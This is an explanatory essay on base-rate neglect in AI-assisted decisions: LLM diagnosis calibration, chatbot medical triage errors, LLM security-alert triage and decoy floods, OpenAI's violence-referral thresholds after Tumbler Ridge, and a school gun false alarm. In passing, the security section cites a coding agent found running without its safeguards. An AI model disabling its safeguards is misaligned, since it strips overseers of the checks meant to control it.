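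A base rate measured in one place can also be wrong for another. *LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on naming causes of death from interviews with relatives at six sites in four countries. GPT-5 identified the cause of an adult's death 48.6 per cent of the time, more often than the older methods. Its estimate of the overall mix of causes scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adjusting its answers for each site to the mix at the other sites raised the average score to 0.77, but on the Tanzanian island of Pemba it lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.53.

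### Confidence on ultra-rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues gave each model a patient's findings and asked for five ranked diagnoses with a confidence for each. One model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranked the correct diagnosis first for 41 per cent of patients with less rare diseases and 4.3 per cent of those with ultra-rare ones. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.42 for the first group and 0.73 for the second. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, its average confidence was roughly 80 per cent in both groups, even though it was almost always wrong about the ultra-rare diseases.

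Some of this rise would occur even with perfect calibration, because the researchers grouped patients by their true disease, which the model could not know. In the invented example, a doctor who gives every patient a 92 per cent chance of having the common disease is perfectly calibrated across all 109 patients. But the doctor is wrong about all nine patients with the rare disease, so the calibration error in that group is 0.92. The Qwen model was overconfident in both groups, so grouping cannot explain all of its error, but the figure of 0.73 doesn't by itself measure base rate neglect.

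The model's stated confidence was still useful for ranking. For ultra-rare cases, a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time. Another common measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. This measure favoured the correct answer 79 per cent of the time for less rare diseases but only 36 per cent of the time for ultra-rare ones, which is worse than chance. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, subtitled "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", warns against this use of word probabilities.

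Ranking diagnoses by confidence can't make wrong ones correct. Suppose a clinic accepts only the most confident 10 per cent of diagnoses. The Qwen model gets 43 of 1,000 ultra-rare cases right, so even a perfect ranking would put only 43 correct answers among the 100 accepted. Larger models can avoid this limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning at length, got 22.4 per cent of the ultra-rare cases right, which is more than enough to fill the accepted 10 per cent.

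A simple program that matched symptoms to disease profiles diagnosed up to 25.6 per cent of cases correctly, but only 5.2 per cent when the researchers strictly removed information that the profiles shared with the test cases. Because matching relies on resemblance, it can work in a collection where every patient has a genetic disease, but it would diagnose such diseases far too often in an ordinary clinic.

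### Over-triage and missed emergencies

Studies of medical chatbots separately count over-triage, which is advice to seek care more urgently than doctors consider necessary, and under-triage, which is the reverse. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health service under-triaged 51.6 per cent of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8 per cent of non-urgent cases. A tendency to choose the middle of the urgency scale can explain both errors, whereas a low threshold for escalation can explain only the over-triage. The service did not under-triage textbook emergencies such as stroke, for which resemblance to typical cases is a good guide.

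The emergency figure is based on only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the same four cases. The under-triage rate was 17 per cent with the original prompts. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the rate was 50 per cent if the models answered freely and 21 per cent if they had to choose a lettered option. The free answers that counted as misses advised same-day care, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if a symptom or home test got worse.

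The format also matters in a larger test. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 527 clear cases, first with four fixed options and then in ordinary conversation. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model | Over-triage, fixed options | Under-triage, fixed options | Over-triage, conversation | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
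| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |

The change in format probably affected how the models turned their assessments into advice, or how the grading model interpreted that advice. It seems unlikely that it made the models assess their patients as healthier.

Half of the cases were emergencies, which nobody can over-triage. Among the rest, Claude's over-triage rate with fixed options was about 15 per cent, twice the figure in the table. A service with few emergencies among its users would see a rate closer to 15 per cent.

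Over-triage can be the right decision. The patient in the invented example has only an 8 per cent chance of the rare disease, but that is well above the escalation threshold if missing the disease is 100 times as bad as a needless referral. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes the same argument about emergencies, where one catastrophic miss can outweigh many false alarms. A high rate of over-triage is therefore weak evidence that a model's estimate of the probability of disease is wrong.

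The best evidence that thresholds matter comes from psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots missed 5.5 per cent of emergencies, and that 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between categories. Those that missed fewer emergencies over-triaged more. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's thresholds, accuracy improved on reworded versions of the same cases, and missed emergencies did not increase.

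This does not prove that the chatbots estimated the risks correctly and applied cautious thresholds. A model that overestimates every danger tenfold would also rank cases correctly and become more accurate when its triage thresholds were moved. Probability estimates from the chatbots could distinguish the two explanations, but the study collected only confidence ratings. The chatbots rated their confidence "high" 95.6 per cent of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed.

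Whether over-triage is defensible also depends on how much harm a needless referral does. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* points out that over-triage can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which harms other patients. One extra referral may do little harm, but a chatbot with millions of users could send so many people there that each extra referral does more.

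If a model over-triages because it has weighed the consequences, its advice should change when the consequences change. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four older open models, using the records of 768 patients at risk of diabetes. Some prompts described a missed case as up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and others described the false alarm as worse. The models should have labelled more patients high-risk as missed cases became worse, and fewer as false alarms did. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording consistently did so. In most of the others, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it described.

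## Alert triage in computer security

Security teams have fuller records of their false alarms than missile officers or doctors do, because software logs every alert. They already use language models to sort these alerts, few of which come from real intrusions. The underlying problem predates these models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, a program that watches computers for signs of a break-in. A 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works through an example.

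### Two intrusions in a million records

A small site has a few dozen workstations, which log 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each affects about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If the system detects every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is:

0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) = 67%

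The same formula gives the rest of the table.

| False-alarm rate | Precision if it detects every intrusion | If it detects 70% | If it detects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |

If a system detects 70 per cent of intrusions, raising that to 100 per cent would increase its precision by a factor of at most about 1.4. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would raise precision from 2 to 67 per cent.

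Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day. With the rates in the bottom row, it gets about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day. One person might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected that person to stop caring about the alarms. He assumed that staff would tolerate at most 50 per cent false alarms, based on studies of power stations and paper mills, because nobody had done such experiments in computer security. Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his site.

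The share of dismissals that turn out to be correct is a poor measure of a triage model, because almost all records are harmless. Even if the system never raised an alarm, 99.998 per cent of its dismissals would be correct.

### Counting real attacks

Axelsson had to guess the base rate, but Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, measured one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitoring raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. Only 1 in 10,000 alerts was connected with a successful attack.

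At least 27 per cent of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were benign triggers, in which the detector worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners for *99% False Positives* and concluded that most supposed false positives are benign triggers. A triage model therefore can't reject them just by checking whether the detector worked. It also needs information about what is normal for the organisation.

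The base rate also depends on what counts as real and on whether the unit is an alert or an attack. It is 2,700 times higher if failed attempts count than if only successful attacks do. About 11,600 alerts at the Illinois centre were connected with attacks, but only 11 attacks succeeded in the period, and four of those raised no network alert. The other seven must have raised more than 1,600 alerts each on average. A model could miss many of an attack's alerts and still catch the attack, unless it missed them all for the same reason. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so a bank's could be very different.

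*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a trade article in The Hacker News, reports that 94.1 per cent of about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools and agents were noise. These were part of a larger set of 16.9 million alerts. Another 5.8 per cent of the AI alerts revealed genuine weaknesses, such as a coding agent running without its safeguards, but no attack. Only 0.02 per cent, about 15 alerts, were real attacks, so the 94.1 per cent figure greatly understates how rare attacks were. The article describes alerts "as seen in our system" from unnamed customers, so the figures apparently come from a security company's own classification of private data, which outsiders can't check.

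### Language models on test sets full of attacks

Published tests of language models usually contain a much larger share of attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 real and 50 false alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet escalated all 50 real alerts and 4 of the false ones, for a precision of 93 per cent. On a second set, with 5 real alerts and 30 false ones, it escalated 4 real alerts and 3 false ones, and its precision fell to 57 per cent. Its false-alarm rate rose only from 8 to 10 per cent, and most of the fall in precision came from the smaller share of real alerts.

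The first set's error rates can be applied to the Illinois base rate by counting a million alerts:

- Real alerts: 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100, all of which the model escalates.
- False alerts: 999,900, of which it escalates 8 per cent, or 79,992.
- Precision: 100 / (100 + 79,992) = 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 800.

GPT-5 escalated 48 of the 50 real alerts and none of the 50 false ones. With so few false alerts tested, however, its false positive rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would make its precision about 0.16 per cent. To show that at least half of its escalations would be real at this base rate, testers would need roughly 31,000 harmless alerts without an error. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall (another word for sensitivity) for a model tested on six alerts, of which apparently only two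 were harmless.

Two other studies had larger test sets. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents, 60 per cent of which represented real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 18 per cent of them attacks, and let it search the surrounding logs. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work and their own design, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides.

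The table includes the best of the five, a single pass with a few searches. Some of the error counts behind it are inferred from the published scores.

| System | Real alerts in test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in test | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Jajodia and colleagues) | 50% | 100% | 8% | 93% | 0.12% |
| GPT-5 (same study) | 50% | 96% | 0 of 50 | 100% | Unknown, perhaps as low as 0.16% |
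| Amazon agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 60% | 97% | 27% | 84% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4.1, single pass (Tsegai and colleagues) | 18% | 60% | 0.1% | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDA (same study) | 18% | 97% | 1.2% | 95% | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that error rates stay the same when the mix of alerts changes, but they may not. The harmless cases in the Amazon test were written to look suspicious, so an ordinary stream of alerts might be easier to triage. The cases also came from records of incidents that a response team had handled, and the human comparison figures are for second-tier analysts, who normally see alerts that somebody has already filtered. A base rate of 60 per cent may be realistic at that stage.

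At the Illinois centre, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would mean between about 1,900 and 10,700 needless escalations a day. Under the 1-in-10,000 threshold used in earlier examples, each would be worth checking, but nine people could not check them all. In the bottom row of Axelsson's table, the same model, performing equally well, would reduce 100 false alarms to eight and keep both true ones, which one person could handle.

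AIDA found 97 per cent of attack alerts and the single pass only 60 per cent, but the single pass seems to have raised one false alarm against AIDA's twelve. At the Illinois base rate, the single pass would have about seven times AIDA's precision. In every million alerts, AIDA would find about 37 more real ones, with about 290 extra false alarms for each. AIDA is the better choice if missing a real alert is more than 290 times as bad as a needless check. One false alarm is too few for an exact comparison, but on a test set with 18 per cent attacks, AIDA appears to find the extra attacks with very few extra false alarms.

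A more basic weakness of the set is that two detection rules, both for malformed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have outperformed AIDA, with 98 per cent recall and no false alarms. Most real web servers also receive malformed requests from harmless visitors and broken software.

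### Attacks that the models dismissed

The five common approaches missed between 40 and 70 per cent of attack alerts, which is the opposite of the error base rate neglect would produce. The models may have reasonably assumed that most alerts are harmless, making their prior for an attack too low for this test. Tsegai and colleagues identify a more specific fault in how a model handled empty search results. In one approach, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when they found some.

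Across the five approaches, the models dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of these (18.4 per cent) were attacks. This is almost exactly the share of attacks in the whole set, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless. Unlike the missile sensors that showed nothing in November 1979, a badly chosen log search can come up empty whether or not there is an attack.

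Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar problem in a simulated company network where 65 of 114 alerts were real. Gemini 4 dismissed about 90 per cent of the false alerts, which raised precision from 57 to 88 per cent. But it also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier detectors had found. A later design used better detectors, sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and let the model dismiss others only when it was at least 90 per cent confident. Whether analysts received any alert about an attack then depended on the model for 25 attacks, and it lost none of them. In three new simulations, it lost 4 of 23 such attacks.

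Training can also give a model an unsuitable escalation threshold. Canale trained a small model that gained 1 point for dismissing a false alert and none for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for dismissing an attack and gained half a point for sending one to review. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, dismissal scores 1 − 2p on average and review scores 0.5p, so dismissal scores higher whenever p is below 40 per cent. Under these rewards, a missed attack is only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review.

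After this training, the model wrongly dismissed between 43 and 86 per cent of alerts for attack types it had not seen, up from 36 per cent beforehand. The reward is a plausible cause of the increase, but Canale could not test this directly. A fivefold penalty for dismissing attacks gave mixed results.

### Alert fatigue

If only 1 escalation in 800 is real, whoever receives the model's escalations faces Axelsson's problem again. Security staff often describe alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss true alarms after seeing many false ones, but there is surprisingly little measured evidence of it.

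*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) analysed data from 51 people, recruited at a university, who judged alarms about logins from two distant cities. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The second group took about 40 per cent longer, and its median precision was 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the first.

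The fall in precision is mostly due to the higher proportion of false alarms in the second group. On average, people in the first group escalated 78 per cent of real alarms and about 28 per cent of false ones. Applied to the second group's alarms, those rates give about 5.5 real escalations and 12 false ones, a precision of 31 per cent. The second group's average precision was 42 per cent, so there is little sign that it judged individual alarms worse. Its average sensitivity was lower (69 per cent against 78 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. With seven real alarms and less than an hour of work, the experiment could easily have missed a fatigue effect that builds up over months.

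The same paper summarises earlier experiments that provide better evidence. Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, although the effect appeared only when 99 per cent of emails were harmless. In other studies, operators who were told that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time responded to roughly that share of its alarms. If missing an event is much worse than making a check, every warning from an alarm that is right a quarter of the time is worth checking, but these operators would ignore about three quarters of them.

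Some alerts go unread because nobody has time to read them. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two thirds of security teams said they could not keep pace. Teams also dismiss alarms in advance by adding exceptions to their detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception added to stop a week of false alarms may therefore suppress a real alarm years later.

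Staff may also investigate a true alarm and decide that it needs no action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff at OpenAI did this in June 2026 with a monitoring alert about the company's own AI agents.

### Flooding a system with false alarms

An attacker can make real alerts a smaller share of the total by creating false ones. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack, because it uses up the defenders' attention. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are more used to false alarms. Hart and Goldwater also worried that an enemy might deliberately confuse NORAD's displays.

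Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of them real, and uses a triage model with AIDA's error rates. The model escalates about 120 false alerts, which is as many as the team can check, and the team has a 97 per cent chance of seeing the real one. If an attacker adds 90,000 decoys that look like ordinary harmless alerts, the model escalates about 1,200 false alerts, and the team can check only a tenth of what the model escalates. If the team picks alerts at random, its chance of seeing the real one falls to about 10 per cent, although the model is as accurate as before.

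Ordinary growth can have a similar effect. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one detection system could find with no more than ten false alarms a day fell from 62 to 32 per cent. The number of AI-related alerts reported in the trade article grew by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and nearly all of the alerts were harmless.

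A model that uses Bayes' rule correctly can still miss an attack hidden among decoys. If it can't tell decoys from other alerts, it should lower its prior for each alert as the decoys multiply. With AIDA's error rates, an escalated alert has a 1 in 120 chance of being real before the decoys arrive. If decoys increase the number of alerts a hundredfold, that chance falls to about 1 in 12,000. This is below the 1-in-10,000 threshold, so a model that applies the threshold strictly dismisses the attack along with the decoys.

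A sudden flood of alerts makes each one less likely to be real without making an attack that day less likely. The Illinois centre had 11 successful attacks in just over four years, or about one every 140 days. If such a flood were 20 times as likely on the day of an attack as on any other day, it would raise the probability of an attack that day from 0.7 per cent to about 13 per cent. A model that scores alerts one at a time can't use this evidence, because the evidence is the number of alerts.

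Grouping alerts with a common origin also helps, because 90,000 decoys from one source then count as a single item, much as Petrov's five reports should have. But the real alert may end up in the same group, and the team may then dismiss it along with the decoys.

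## Screening for mass violence: Tumbler Ridge and the Baltimore County gun alert

A needless check in computer security takes some of an analyst's time. When an alert concerns a person who may be planning to kill, a needless check can put someone innocent in front of armed police, and failing to make a necessary one can lead to many deaths. Two alerts from 2025 ended in opposite errors. In June, staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looked at an account whose owner later killed eight people, and decided not to call the police. In October, police in Maryland pointed guns at a student because of a gun alert that school staff had already cancelled.

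### The account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but made no referral. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in an attack that included a school shooting. In a letter to the Canadian government later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that at the time of the ban the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

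"Credible" refers to how likely an attack is, and "imminent" to how soon it would happen. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June could have been right that nothing was imminent even if the user was already dangerous. Asking about timing is sensible because, if an attack is a long way off, the company can wait for more evidence before it involves the police. But waiting only helps if the company keeps watching, and after a ban it has no more activity on the account to watch. The user also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

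The old threshold seems to have depended heavily on explicit detail. According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of flagged attackers mention all three, and that 1 in 100,000 harmless flagged users does. Mentioning all three then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000, which is very strong evidence. Failing to mention all three has a ratio of about 0.9, which hardly changes the odds. Under a rule that requires all three, police would almost never be sent to an innocent person, but nine out of ten flagged attackers would be missed.

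If OpenAI's reviewers made a mistake in June 2025, it was therefore probably not base rate neglect, because they didn't conclude from a frightening conversation that an attack was coming. They may instead have been reassured by the absence of a detail, when that absence was very weak evidence.

AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms over failures to report violence. Such objections deserve more weight if employees made them before an attack rather than after it. Even early objections are hard to assess without knowing how many other accounts the same employees wanted to report, and how many of those users committed no violence.

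### From a letter to 200 referrals

O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would keep strengthening its referral criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users in distress to local help, and get better at finding banned users who return. The company would also periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to flag accounts.

That last promise concerns the automated system, which did flag the attacker's account. A more sensitive screen would have made no difference in this case and would have given reviewers more to read.

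O'Leary also admits in the letter that, under the newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered it today. The criteria may not have been written after the fact to catch this one attacker, because O'Leary dates some of the changes to "several months ago". If they did change before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary does not mention any such review. It would have taken fairly little work, because people had already read those conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban.

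Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police. A few days later the company published a general description of its procedures. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the description does not mention the attack. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, first look for signs of danger. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context, and dismiss them, ban the user or ask for a closer look. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

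The company kept the words "imminent" and "credible" but now applies them more flexibly. It also said that some risks show only in a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. This is reasonable, but when a user returns to one violent fantasy five times, that is probably closer to one signal than to five, like the five reports from Petrov's satellite.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes the other measures in the announcement. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence.

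The number of referrals is very weak evidence of how well the screening works, because the people referred could be the most dangerous on the platform or a nearly random selection of its angriest users. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many accounts the system flagged, how many of those staff reviewed, what the police found or how many referrals concerned harmless people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also did not say how many users it banned or chats it ended, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

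OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is about cyberstalking in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil who is accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers with ChatGPT over two months. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. According to Rijo, the farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

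Neither story shows whether the referral was correct, and a full list of outcomes would only partly show it. If police stop an attack, the person they stopped can plausibly say that it would never have happened. Police can still report whether they found weapons or written plans, or learned that the person was writing a thriller.

OpenAI does publish other counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. Reports of abusive images are easier to verify because the image already exists, whereas a referral about violence is partly a forecast. That explains why error rates would be hard to publish, but not why OpenAI doesn't publish a count of accounts reviewed. The company's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may include one.

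### Fifty attackers among 500 million users

Since the real figures are missing, invented ones have to show what such a screen is up against. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 will commit a mass attack in the coming year. The prior is 1 in 10 million. An automated screen flags 90 per cent of the future attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

- Attackers flagged: 50 × 0.9 = 45.
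- Harmless users flagged: 499,999,950 × 0.001 = about 500,000.
- Share of flagged users who are attackers: 45 / 500,045 = 0.009 per cent, or about 1 in 11,000.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which would be exceptionally high for software that predicts violence from conversation.

Human reviewers must then find the 45 attackers among the people flagged. For half of their referrals to be real attackers, review must multiply the odds that a flagged person is an attacker by about 11,000, roughly twelve times the factor the screen achieves. The table covers different rates of wrongly referring harmless people, assuming that reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the flagged attackers, or 36 people.

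| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer | Harmless people referred | Attackers referred | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 36 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 36 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 36 | 42% |

Reviewers who correctly clear 99 per cent of harmless users still refer about 140 people for each attacker among them. To match the bottom row, they must wrongly refer a harmless user in only one of every 10,000 conversations, all of which software has already flagged as alarming.

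Reviewing 500,045 flags at ten minutes per account would also take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 50 people. The subtitle of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of messages. If reviewers fall behind, they may correctly identify an attacker only after the attack.

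A more sensitive screen would not solve this. Suppose the developers lower its threshold so that it catches 95 per cent of attackers but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of other users. It would then catch two or three more attackers but add two million harmless people to the queue.

A second reading also adds less evidence than the table might suggest, because reviewers and software look at the same words. Both can mistake a novelist's draft or a grim joke for a real threat. OpenAI gives its staff the surrounding conversation because context helps, but the most useful new evidence is often outside the chat. One of the better arguments for telling the police early is that they may be able to find out whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before, which the company can't do.

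At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year. Even if all 50 hypothetical attackers were among them, they would make up only 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent would not necessarily be mistakes. Both stories that OpenAI chose were about threats other than a mass shooting, and stalking and domestic violence are far more common than massacres. A referral programme that covers every kind of serious violence has a much higher base rate, and could be worthwhile even if it never caught a mass killer. But its success at catching stalkers would be poor evidence that it can catch mass killers.

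### Judging a threshold by one attack

The Tumbler Ridge attack is only weak evidence that the threshold was too high, even though a referral might have prevented it. In the invented example, the screen misses 5 attackers a year. The reviewers catch four in five of the attackers it flags and miss another 9, so 14 attacks a year would happen without a referral. A badly chosen threshold might lead to 30. At least one missed attack is almost certain under either threshold, so a single miss does little to show which one was in use.

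Whether OpenAI should have told the police depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming. If it saw 20 accounts like this one in a year and one owner became a killer, the probability for each was 5 per cent, and not telling the police looks very hard to defend. If it saw 20,000 and still only one owner became a killer, the probability for each was 1 in 20,000, which is below the 1-in-10,000 escalation threshold from the earlier examples, even though the conversation and the deaths are the same. Only OpenAI could say which number is closer to the truth, and it would have to work from accounts that it may have reviewed inconsistently.

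Hindsight also makes the evidence look stronger. Someone who reads a violent message after a massacre knows which of its many possible meanings turned out to be true. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator could mix the June 2025 conversation with others from the same month, remove anything that identifies the user, and ask experienced reviewers to choose which to refer. If they reliably chose it without also choosing thousands of others, that would be strong evidence against the original decision.

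A single case can still expose faults in the procedure. OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed this user's second account. That is a defect whether the right threshold is 1 per cent or 1 in 100,000, although nobody can say that finding the account would have prevented the attack.

The families of some victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, as NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports. A court will look closely at one account and will probably hear much less about similar accounts that led to no violence.

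### A cancelled alarm that reached the police

The false alarm in Baltimore County, Maryland, began with image-recognition software, not a language model. Omnilert's software searches pictures from school cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the number of cameras at over 7,000. If each supplied one picture a second for eight hours, the software would examine about 200 million pictures a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million would still produce two false alarms daily. The frame rate and error rate are invented, but they illustrate why a district with very few guns in its schools can expect regular gun alerts.

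The district plans for this by having trained safety staff check each alert before anyone calls the police. On 20 October 2025, the software sent an alert from Kenwood High School at 7.04 p.m., and the reviewers correctly cancelled it within two minutes. But at 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7.23.

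A student had been sitting outside with friends after football practice, eating crisps. By his account in Griffin (2025), officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the crisp bag. The cause of the alert is still in dispute. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag, while Maryland's inspector general for education concluded in November that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand.

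The inspector general's report is more useful on the next thirteen minutes. According to The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

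The district says that principals receive these alerts only for awareness. But a message about a gun makes most people want to act, and the principal had no way to know that the cancellation mattered more than the picture. Each additional recipient adds to the risk. If the district had sent 3,000 alerts to fifteen people each, there would have been 45,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation. If only one in 10,000 of those led to a call to the police, the district could expect four or five needless police responses.

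The alarm also seemed more certain each time someone passed it on. It started as an image for review, but by the time officers arrived it had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like something a witness saw. Fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police, so the probability of a gun was low when the alert went out. Suppose it was 1 per cent, and that reviewers cancel 99 per cent of harmless alerts and mistakenly cancel 5 per cent of real ones. After the cancellation, the probability would be about 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. The officers didn't know either probability when they received the report from a school principal, a source that normally deserves to be taken seriously. They also could not tell that the report rested entirely on a picture that specialists had already rejected.

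One of those specialists worked with the county police department, so the correction had reached the police more than ten minutes before the principal's call, but it had not reached the officers who went to the school. In November 1979, by contrast, the American command posts decided together, on one call, that the reported attack was false.

Retraining staff, which the district has done, may help for a while. The inspector general also recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing. The app seems the better remedy, provided it replaces the alert with the cancellation everywhere the alert can be opened. If the cancellation arrives as a separate message, everyone who saw the alert has to find that message too. A language model that summarises incoming messages could make the principal's mistake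 if it receives the alert but not the cancellation, or if it treats the principal's call as independent confirmation.

The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. This doesn't rule out bias, because software can produce more false alarms for one group without using race as an input, for instance if it misreads dark hands in poor light. Only a comparison of false-alarm rates would show whether it does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called if the students had been white, which no finding about the software can answer.

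### What a referral costs

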